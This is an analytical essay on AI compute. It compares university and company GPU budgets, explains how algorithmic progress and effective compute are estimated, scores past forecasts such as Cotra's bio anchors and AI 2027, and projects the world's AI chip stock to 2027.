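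Some European countries have larger public machines. JUPITER in Germany has roughly 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips and Isambard-AI in Britain has about 5,400. Each chip has the peak speed of an H100, so even Isambard-AI has about three times the computing power of the NAIRR Pilot's federal GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues confirmed that a Swiss national initiative planned 10,000 GPUs for the country's universities. These machines also serve other sciences, so their chip counts are upper limits on what AI researchers can use.

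### A university group, a national allocation and a company

Suppose a university group has eight A100s for a year, which is at the upper end of what the surveys found. At the 20% utilization assumed for research experiments, it can perform

8 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.20 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.6 × 10²² FLOP

The table applies the same utilization to everyone. The typical project uses four GPUs, assumed to be A100s, for 123 days. Both numbers are medians from a survey by Hao and colleagues.

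| | Hardware | H100e-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical published project | Four A100s for 123 days | 3,700 | 2.7 × 10²¹ |
| University group | Eight A100s for a year | 22,000 | 1.6 × 10²² |
| Average national allocation | Shared machines | 21,000 | 1.5 × 10²² |
| OpenAI's research in 2025 | 450,000 H100e on average | 3.9 billion | 2.8 × 10²⁷ |

An average allocation would roughly double the group's compute for a year. Even then, OpenAI would have about 90,000 times as much compute for research. Using only its own chips, the group would need nearly 1,400 years to train Llama 3.1 405B, even if it reached the 35% utilization of a good training run.

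However, comparing a company with a group exaggerates the difference between individual researchers. If the group has five members and OpenAI has 1,000 research staff, OpenAI has about 900 times as much compute per person, excluding the allocation. Hanson's question matters here too. An OpenAI researcher rarely controls an equal share of the fleet, because the company can put much of it into one large run. The per-person ratio is better for comparing everyday experiments, and the ratio between organisations is better for comparing the largest runs each could attempt.

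### Cheaper chips, rented chips and free models

Falling prices don't close the compute gap between universities and companies, because they help everyone who buys chips. If both pay the same price, the ratio between their compute equals the ratio between their budgets, whatever that price is. Cheaper chips do let universities run experiments they couldn't afford before. Speed per dollar has grown 1.37-fold a year, while the typical set-up in NLP papers grew 1.69-fold a year, which suggests that spending on each set-up also rose by about 23% a year. By comparison, OpenAI's fleet grew 4.5-fold in 2025.

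Renting suits short bursts better than year-round work. At $2.65 an hour, a group with eight A100s could rent 1,000 H100s for a day for about $64,000 and do work that would take its own chips 13 months. But providers don't always have 1,000 chips free, and most academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had no cloud budget at all. For steady use, owning was much cheaper. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a server with eight A100s at under $200,000, against about $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon for five years. That is $0.57 per GPU-hour against $1.85, so buying was cheaper if the server was busy more than about 31% of the time, not counting electricity and staff.

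Researchers can also train models faster by using their hardware more efficiently. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues tested combinations of known software techniques and found a way to repeat the training on four A100s in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. With default settings, it would have taken 41 days on the same four chips.

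Free models probably offset more of the divide than cheaper chips do. A researcher who downloads Llama 3.1 405B gets the result of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, about 2,400 years of the university group's research compute. Many academics work this way. In Hao and colleagues' sample, 13% of papers concerned pre-training, while 49% studied how trained models perform or how to run them. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), an NSF workshop report, likewise expects few researchers to need hundreds of GPUs for weeks and many to need four to eight. But to learn how different training data or a different design would have changed a model, researchers usually have to train again. They also depend on companies continuing to release their models.

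Large set-ups are also a weak predictor of influential papers. The top fifth of papers by GPU capacity in Chen and colleagues' data had 84–90% of the total capacity each year from 2020 to 2023, but only 27–32% of the citations. With topic, year and team size held constant, ten times as much capacity was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank. This suggests that a group with four GPUs can still do work that others value. The data are little help in judging how much the divide harms the field, because they include only papers that researchers had enough compute to write.

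## Adjusting for better algorithms

The comparisons so far count every operation equally, whatever it achieves. But a group with four GPUs can train a better language model in 2026 than it could have trained on the same GPUs in 2020, because network designs, training methods and training data have improved. Effective compute includes these gains by multiplying physical compute by an efficiency factor relative to a base year:

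effective compute = physical compute × g^(years since the base year)

Here g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. If g is 3, matching the performance of a model that took 9 × 10²² FLOP to train in the base year takes 3 × 10²² FLOP a year later and 10²² FLOP the year after that.

At 2026 rental prices, $1 million buys about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The table converts this budget into 2020-style compute, the amount someone limited to the methods and data of 2020 would need to get the same result.

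| Yearly gain (g) | Gain over six years | 2020-style compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 15 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 729 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 4.5 × 10²⁹ |

Researchers have proposed all three rates. Using a rate of 3 instead of 1.57 raises the estimate almost 50-fold, which is more than most errors in converting hardware would change it.

Effective and physical compute are also easy to confuse because both are given in FLOP. The 3.3 × 10²⁶ in the table is effective compute in 2020 terms, while the 2.2 × 10²⁶ estimated for GPT-4.5 is physical compute from 2024. Converted to 2020 terms at the same rate, the GPT-4.5 figure becomes 1.8 × 10²⁸, or 54 times what the $1 million buys.

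### How researchers measure the gain

The usual method is to collect models of many dates and sizes, fit an equation for performance against compute and date, and work out how much compute a year is worth. In its simplest form, the equation is

score = a × log₁₀(training compute) + b × year + constant

The base-10 logarithm of the compute needed for a given score falls by b/a each year, so g = 10^(b/a). If ten times the compute adds 10 points and a year of progress adds 5, then g is 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

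Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the first large estimate of this kind for language models. They used about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 that had results on standard collections of text. Their measure of performance was loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better:

loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

Effective parameters (N_eff) and effective data (D_eff) are the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with time. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows at the sum of their growth rates. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

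Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This gives a yearly gain, g, of about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but they caution that they never observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Physical training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it contributed more to progress than efficiency did.

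A simpler method is to choose a level of performance and plot the least compute that any model has needed to reach it by each date. The slope of the line gives g. But each line has only a few points, and the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain in a month annualises to 5¹², or about 244 million times a year.

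### Current estimates

In February 2026, Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The study's central estimate is still about 3 times a year for pre-training, but with updated data its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He says this guess might change from one day to the next.

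The highest estimates depend heavily on how the analyst averages. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line for each of many capability levels, then takes a subjectively weighted average to get the figure in its title. The median from the same analysis is 16 times a year, according to Ho's review. Both figures describe how quickly later models match a capability level already reached, which can be easier than reaching a new one.

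The 2024 study's equation also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the equation can attribute the effect of one to the other. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

Ho still thinks "several times per year" is likely, because different methods and individual cases point to it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Comparing such models gives a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

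### Gains that depend on scale

A single value of g implies that a small laboratory gains as much from new methods as a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs (an older network design) to Transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

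They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they set a stricter target for loss. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, the gains were:

| Improvement | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 |
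| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The gain from better algorithms averages 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over a decade. In the extrapolation, the Transformer's advantage grows 63% a year while compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so a training run with ten times the compute benefits about 2.2 times as much from switching to the Transformer.

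The adjustment depends on the base year as much as on the scale. Transformers appeared in 2017, and most language researchers had switched to them by 2020, so an estimate that starts from 2020 should leave out the gain from that switch, which is the largest in the table. The other gains multiply to about 9.5 from 2017 to 2023, or 1.5 times a year, and the estimate should use that rate instead of 2.1.

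Gundlach and colleagues' results contrast sharply with the 2024 study, which estimated the Transformer's advantage at only 6.6-fold for 10²² FLOP. Its equation assumed that Transformers lower the loss by a fixed percentage at every size, so it could hardly have detected a growing advantage. The gap between the two totals is also larger than Gundlach and colleagues report. They compare their 3,360 with the earlier 22,000 and find a 6.5-fold gap, but the 22,000 counts progress from 2014, while theirs starts in 2012. If the compute needed had halved every eight months from 2012, the earlier total would be about 93,000, nearly 28 times theirs.

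The main weakness of the scale argument is that it relies on extrapolating from LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to budgets of up to about 10²³ FLOP, at least a million times larger. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. Ho points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent gains can't easily explain. Large developers have probably gained more than small ones since 2012, but the experiments are too small to show how much more.

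### Better data and post-training

Much of the gain may come from data rather than algorithms. Beren Millidge objects in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that forecasters use "algorithmic progress" for whatever remains after they account for compute. Ho and colleagues likewise say their method can't separate better algorithms from better text.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, used experiments to separate the effects of better data and better training recipes. They took a public language-model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of these, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57 times a year. As in Gundlach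 and colleagues' experiments, multiplying the separate gains overstated the total, here giving 44-fold, almost three times too high.

For a group that adopts new recipes but has to train on its own fixed collection of text, a researcher should use a growth factor of 1.24 a year, because the group gets only the gain from recipes. Using 1.57 instead would overstate the group's effective compute fourfold over six years.

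Patel and Han don't treat 1.57 as the rate for leading developers. Their models were too small to benefit from some improvements, and their experiments left out synthetic data and newly collected text. Careful filtering might also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They think the main value of better recipes may have been to make very large training runs possible, an effect that a small experiment can't measure.

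Post-training is harder to measure because companies publish little about the compute they use for it. One estimate in Ho's review puts the gain from early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, at roughly 10-fold on some science and mathematics benchmarks. But these models also use more compute for each answer, which offsets part of the compute saved in training.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, can produce gains that disappear when the larger model's training is counted. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute, which is a 33-fold gain if BERT's own training is left out. But DistilBERT was trained on BERT's output, and training both models took 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation therefore helps other groups catch up with less compute, but it doesn't reduce the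 compute the first developer needs to reach a new level.

### Other tasks have other rates

A gain measured on one task may not apply to another. The studies below all appear in Ho and colleagues' survey of earlier work, and the yearly rates follow from their totals or doubling times.

| Task | Period | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet at image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Image recognition, from a fitted equation | Since 2012 | 2.5 |
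| Learning games and simulated movement by trial and error | Varies by task | 1.6–5.3 |
| Linear programming | About 2001–2020 | 1.1 |
| Mixed-integer linear programming | About 2001–2020 | 1.2 |

The figures for trial-and-error learning measure how much experience a program needs, not how much compute, so even the units differ. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* applied the 2.5 for image recognition to future AI systems using a "domain transfer multiplier". The multiplier's values came from an internal poll, so the conversion relied on judgement.

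Results can differ between tests of language models too. In Patel and Han's experiment, models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did worse than models trained on an older and narrower collection of web pages. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so they captured little of the benefit of the Pile's variety. The models trained on the Pile might have done better on a programming test.

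Algorithms for neural networks have improved at broadly similar rates across images, language and games, which supports using a rough factor of 2 or 3 a year for a task nobody has measured. That figure shouldn't be applied to the symbolic programs of the 1960s or to chess machines, which did different kinds of work.

### The price of reaching a benchmark score

The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score with an AI model has fallen much faster than the compute needed for training. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter.

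In Roodman and Bye's main example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fell more slowly for games (7- to 10-fold a year) than for mathematics (16- to 19-fold). They fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

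This price reflects cheaper chips, smaller models that match older large ones, more efficient serving software, and shifts in profit margins. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a factor of about 8.7 for everything else.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of better algorithms. They looked only at open models, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. Their estimate of algorithmic progress, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, was about a factor of 3 per year. This matches the central estimate for pre-training but supports it only loosely, because it concerns the cost of running models.

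Using 13 for g in the training example would count cheaper chips twice, since the $1 million was already converted at 2026 prices. Over six years, it would give a gain of nearly 5 million instead of 729.

### Which figure to report, and how to avoid counting gains twice

Physical compute is the better measure for comparing machines, budgets or organisations, and for any history that starts before deep learning. It also suits a company's total research compute better, because experiments serve many purposes and no single benchmark covers them all. Effective compute is a narrower measure of how much training someone would need now to match a particular earlier model. An estimate of effective compute should state the base year, the task, the approximate size of the training run and the value of g. It should also include the physical figure so that readers can substitute another rate.

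Each improvement should enter the calculation only once:

| Improvement | Where to count it |
|---|---|
| Faster or cheaper chips | Peak speed, or the price per chip-hour |
| Training in FP8 instead of FP16 | Peak speed |
| Software that keeps chips busier | Utilization |
| Mixture of experts | Efficiency factor |
| Better training data | Efficiency factor, if the researcher has the data |
| Distillation | Efficiency factor, with the larger model's compute stated separately |

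The effect of number formats is counted in peak speed, because the 6ND rule gives the same number of operations in FP8 as in FP16. Gundlach and colleagues note that software such as FlashAttention, which reduces traffic between a chip and its memory, saves time without reducing the FLOP count. The faster training of Pythia-1B on four A100s is a gain of this kind, so it raises utilization and should not also raise g.

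Applying the 6ND rule to all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, instead of only the active ones, would overstate physical compute. Multiplying by g would then add the benefit of the design to a figure that is already too high.

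## Projecting to a coming year, and how past projections did

An estimate for a coming year starts from the same records as one for a past year, with assumptions about growth added. Forecasters use two methods. One extends a measured trend:

compute in year Y = compute in the base year × g^(Y − base year)

The other forecasts the causes of growth separately and multiplies them:

effective compute affordable in year Y = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × efficiency factor

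Extending a trend takes only two observations and works well until the causes of the trend change, but the formula does not show when that will happen. Multiplying the components makes limits easier to see, because we can compare the forecast spending with a company's revenue or a country's GDP. However, this method needs more inputs, and a tenfold error in any of them causes a tenfold error in the result. Cotra used it in 2020, and we can now check her inputs for 2025.

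### Forecasts of price and spending for 2025

Cotra wanted to know when a developer could afford to train a transformative model. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that after 2025 the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and spending on the largest training run would double every two years. She capped that spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest country, citing the Manhattan Project as one precedent.

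A second set of forecasts comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its participants included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, converted their answers into inputs for Cotra's model. The questions weren't identical to Cotra's, and only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each one.

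To score the price forecasts, take an H100 at $2 an hour and 30% utilization:

3,600 / 2 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar

| | Cotra in 2020, for 2025 | Superforecasters in 2022, for 2024 (90% range) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ (3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸) | About 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion | $35 million ($10–70 million) | About $390 million in 2024, $600–900 million in 2025 |
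| Size of the largest run, from the two rows above | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²⁶ in 2024, 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025 |

The 2024 results are the estimates for GPT-4.5. For 2025, the largest run Epoch AI knows of is SpaceXAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The low end of its cost in the table assumes $1.43 per chip-hour and 35% utilization, and the high end assumes $2 and 30%. The run could have cost more than this because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently.

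Both price forecasts were good. Cotra's was about a quarter too low and the superforecasters' about a third too high. Consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so in 2020 dollars the actual figure is closer to 6.6 × 10¹⁷, which slightly favours the superforecasters.

The superforecasters did much worse on spending. GPT-4.5 probably cost about eleven times their median forecast and more than five times the top of their range. They made their final forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of their teams argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years and that large companies were cutting costs. Hadshar explains that low forecasts came from applying a modest multiplier to current costs, while higher ones started from company budgets or past megaprojects and assumed that spending would rise quickly to those levels.

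Cotra started from what companies could afford. She noted that a company like Google could afford $1 billion, and that this amount was consistent with the growth in training compute that OpenAI had reported in 2018. If the cost estimate for Grok 4 is right, her figure was at most about 1.7 times too high.

In 2022 Cotra revised both inputs. After a fall in technology shares, she thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was a little less likely, which was a small step in the right direction. But her new price forecast was much less accurate than the old one. She raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, about seven times the figure in the table. She gave three reasons: a newer chip was two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid two to three times less than the listed rent, and utilization had risen from a third to about half. Together these factors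 multiply to between 6 and 14. But utilization in most published runs has stayed below half, and in 2025 OpenAI seems to have paid close to market rates.

The accuracy of the price forecasts also depends on how price is defined. In 2023, Hadshar compared the forecasts with an Epoch AI estimate and concluded that Cotra's revised figure would prove more accurate than the superforecasters'. A different way of calculating price could explain that conclusion. An H100 bought for $30,000 and run at peak speed for four years performs about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, close to Cotra's revised figure. That calculation leaves out electricity, the rest of the data center and the time the chip's arithmetic units spend waiting for data, so the rental figure is better for estimating what a training budget buys.

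With Cotra's own inputs, her model gave a 46% chance that the compute for a transformative model would be affordable by 2050. With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance was about 20%. Hadshar found that the largest cause of the difference was the assumed growth in spending after 2025. The superforecasters' answers implied that spending would double every 8.4 years, whereas OpenAI planned to triple its total compute spending in 2026.

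### The error in algorithmic progress

Cotra's largest error was in the third component. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares her forecast and Tom Davidson's 2023 update with later data. The growth rates come from John Crox's report card on Davidson's model.

| | Forecast growth a year | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute for the largest runs | 2.8 (implied by the other two rows) | 3.6 |
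| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Over five years, growth of 10.7 times a year produces about 230 times as much effective compute as growth of 3.6 times a year. On a log scale, algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the gap. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which the forecasts left out. Alexander calls the forecasts of spending and price "pretty close".

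Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She expected slower progress towards a transformative model than on such a narrow, well-defined task, so she assumed a longer halving time of two to three years. The halving time for language models has probably been closer to eight months.

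The later estimates are uncertain too. The efficiency gain of 3.0 is the central value of a very wide range, and the 3.6 for physical compute is based partly on companies' plans. Epoch AI finds that the compute of the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would make the forecast's error larger.

Cotra's model used a single value for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that this made its results overconfident. Drawing each growth rate from a range, as Denain and Wu did with prices and utilization, would have given more weight to the fast growth that followed and shown that the result depended heavily on the input Cotra had studied least.

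### A trend that had to break

OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5 times a year. Anyone who extends a trend this steep should work out when it will reach a limit:

years until the limit = ln(limit ÷ current level) ÷ ln(g of the trend ÷ g of the limit)

In 2022, CSET projected OpenAI's trend forward. If the price of computation stayed the same, a single training run would cost more than the GDP of the United States by June 2026. If prices halved every two years, that would happen in May 2027, only eleven months later. Chips would run out even sooner, since by December 2025 training one model would take every AI chip in every data center for three years.

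CSET's count of chips was rough and probably too high, but this hardly affected the conclusion. With growth of 11.5 times a year, a tenfold error in the number of chips moves the date when the trend reaches its limit by ln 10 / ln 11.5, or about 0.94 years. Even a poor estimate of the limit gives a useful date when the trend grows much faster than the limit.

The trend broke well before those dates. Epoch AI reports evidence that it was already breaking when OpenAI published it. CSET calculated that a training run of 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in October 2021 would have been a year behind the trend. If the trend had continued, the largest run in July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, would have been about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 800 times the compute estimated for Grok 4.

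But after that trend ended, the largest runs still grew by a factor of 5 a year, or more than a hundredfold over the next three years. CSET had expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. The calculation was good evidence that growth of 11.5 times a year would stop, but it was almost no help in predicting how fast compute would grow afterward.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

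The supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, forecast chip production from its physical inputs. It assumed that the output of AI chips would grow by a factor of 1.65 a year, limited by advanced packaging (which joins processors to their memory) and high-bandwidth memory. It also assumed that chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year. Multiplying the two gives growth in total computing power of about 2.2 times a year.

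| | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.7 million sold |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12–16 million in operation |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 40 million sold by the end of September |
| Leading company's average in 2025 | 1 million | 0.9 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's average in 2026 | 4 million | 2.9 million (OpenAI, from planned spending) |
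| Leading company's compute spending in 2026 | $30–40 billion | About $50 billion planned |

The forecast for the end of 2025 was only 10% below the number of chips sold by then, but this was partly because its starting figure was too high and its growth rate too low, and the two errors partly cancelled. The stock of chips sold tripled in 2025, while in the forecast it roughly doubled. If the forecast is read as chips in operation, it was somewhat too high for 2025 and may turn out about right for 2026.

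The forecast was further off on cost. Its spending and chip numbers imply that the leading company's price per H100e-hour would fall by about 40% between 2025 and 2026, to around $1, but rental prices rose. Using the forecast's prices to convert OpenAI's 2026 budget into chips would therefore overstate its fleet by a factor of about two. Total spending on AI data centers also grew faster than forecast. The forecast had it reaching $1 trillion a year in 2027, but in May 2026 Epoch AI expected the annual rate to approach $1 trillion in 2026.

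### What could slow growth now

The most visible limit is money. A trillion dollars a year is almost 1% of the world's economic output, and Epoch AI notes that capital spending already takes most of the operating profits of the companies leading construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to draw on savings, borrow or find outside investors. Even so, in an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI found that financing was unlikely to be the first obstacle to more compute for leading developers.

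The component method shows how much depends on this spending. The largest companies' capital spending has grown about 70% a year, and the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year:

1.70 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5

This matches the measured growth in quarterly chip sales. If spending grew by only 20% a year, the same calculation would give 1.8. If spending kept growing by 70% a year, it would rise from 1% of world output in 2026 to between 4% and 5% in 2029. So growth at the present rate can't continue for many years unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

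Electricity is a tighter constraint in some places than in others. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months (2.3 times a year), while the record for computing power has doubled every seven (3.3 times a year). Computing power per watt at the largest sites has therefore improved by about 1.4 times a year, which reduces but doesn't remove the need for new power stations. Adding 100 million H100e of Nvidia's GB200 chips would take about 83 gigawatts for the computing equipment alone, or 6% of the total US generating capacity that AI 2027 projected for 2027. Rubin chips should need less power for the same amount of computing.

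After 2027, the supply of advanced wafers could slow growth. AI 2027 expected packaging and memory to be the bottlenecks until then, because AI chips used only a small part of the most advanced wafer production, at most 3% in 2023. As that share rises, AI chip makers will have less capacity to take over from makers of phones and other electronics. AI 2027 expected the number of chips to then grow about 1.25 times a year, down from 1.65. With the same gains in efficiency, total computing power would grow only 1.7 times a year.

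### When leading developers run out of room

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's only while its share of the world total is rising. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. They are growing a third faster than the total, so after t years

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

Their share of the world's compute reaches 80% after ln 4 / ln(4/3), or 4.8, years. By the same formula, it reaches 100% about nine months later, and after that their compute can't grow faster than the world's total.

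The result depends heavily on the difference between the two rates. If the world total grows 2.5 times a year instead of 3, OpenAI and Anthropic reach 80% in 2.9 years. If their own growth also slows to 3 times a year, they take 7.6 years. According to Epoch AI, their actual share at the end of 2025 was probably 15–20%, so a forecast that either company will quadruple its compute every year into the 2030s is almost certainly wrong.

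The size of a single training run has a nearer limit. If training compute grows 5 times a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a run at the end of 2027 would use 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 35% utilization, it would occupy about 9.4 million H100e for 100 days. OpenAI expects its power capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, as Epoch AI supposes for illustration, and the chips are as efficient as GB200s, the company would have about 14.5 million H100e by the end of that year. The run would take roughly two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $45 billion.

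OpenAI spent about a tenth of its R&D compute budget on final runs in 2024. It could concentrate much more of its fleet on one run, or train for longer than 100 days. But the comparison suggests that growth of 5 times a year will be hard to sustain through 2027, which the trend alone doesn't show.

### The world's stock at the end of 2027

The simplest projection multiplies the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 by two years of growth:

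20 million × 2.5² = 125 million H100e

20 million × 3² = 180 million H100e

The lower rate comes from quarterly sales and the higher one from growth in the stock during 2025. Applying a sales growth rate to the stock is a mistake, though the error is small here. If annual sales grow by a factor of 2.5 each year from their 2025 level, the total reaches about 136 million.

Newer data provide a better starting point. By the end of September 2026, chip makers had sold about 40 million H100e in total, including roughly 8 million in the third quarter. The table adds five quarters of sales to that total, assuming different growth rates.

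| Growth in quarterly sales, at a yearly rate | Total sold by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| None | 80 million H100e |
| 1.7 times | 100 million |
| 2.5 times | 124 million |
| 3.3 times | 147 million |

The total would reach 180 million only if quarterly sales grew about 4.4-fold a year from now on. That growth would be closer to the 2023 surge than to any growth since, so 180 million now looks too high. Flat sales also seem unlikely while OpenAI and Anthropic are still expanding quickly, but they remain possible given the surplus of rental chips in November 2026.

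The most likely figure is about 125 million, with a reasonable range of 90 to 160 million. The range allows for errors in both the starting count and the growth rate. Its width is a judgement, because there have been too few years of rapid growth to calculate a reliable interval.

Some of the chips sold by the end of 2027 will not be running yet. At the central growth rate, about 99 million H100e would be in operation by then if installation takes one quarter, and 79 million if it takes two. If half of the computing power sold in 2027 comes from Rubin chips, counting them by 16-bit speed instead of 8-bit speed also lowers the estimated total sold from 124 million H100e to about 104 million.

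With a one-quarter delay, the stock in operation would grow from 40 million to 99 million H100e during 2027 and average about 65 million. At peak FP16 speed, 65 million H100s could perform 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP in a year, about seven times the figure for 2025. Counting Rubin chips by their own 16-bit speed would lower this total somewhat.
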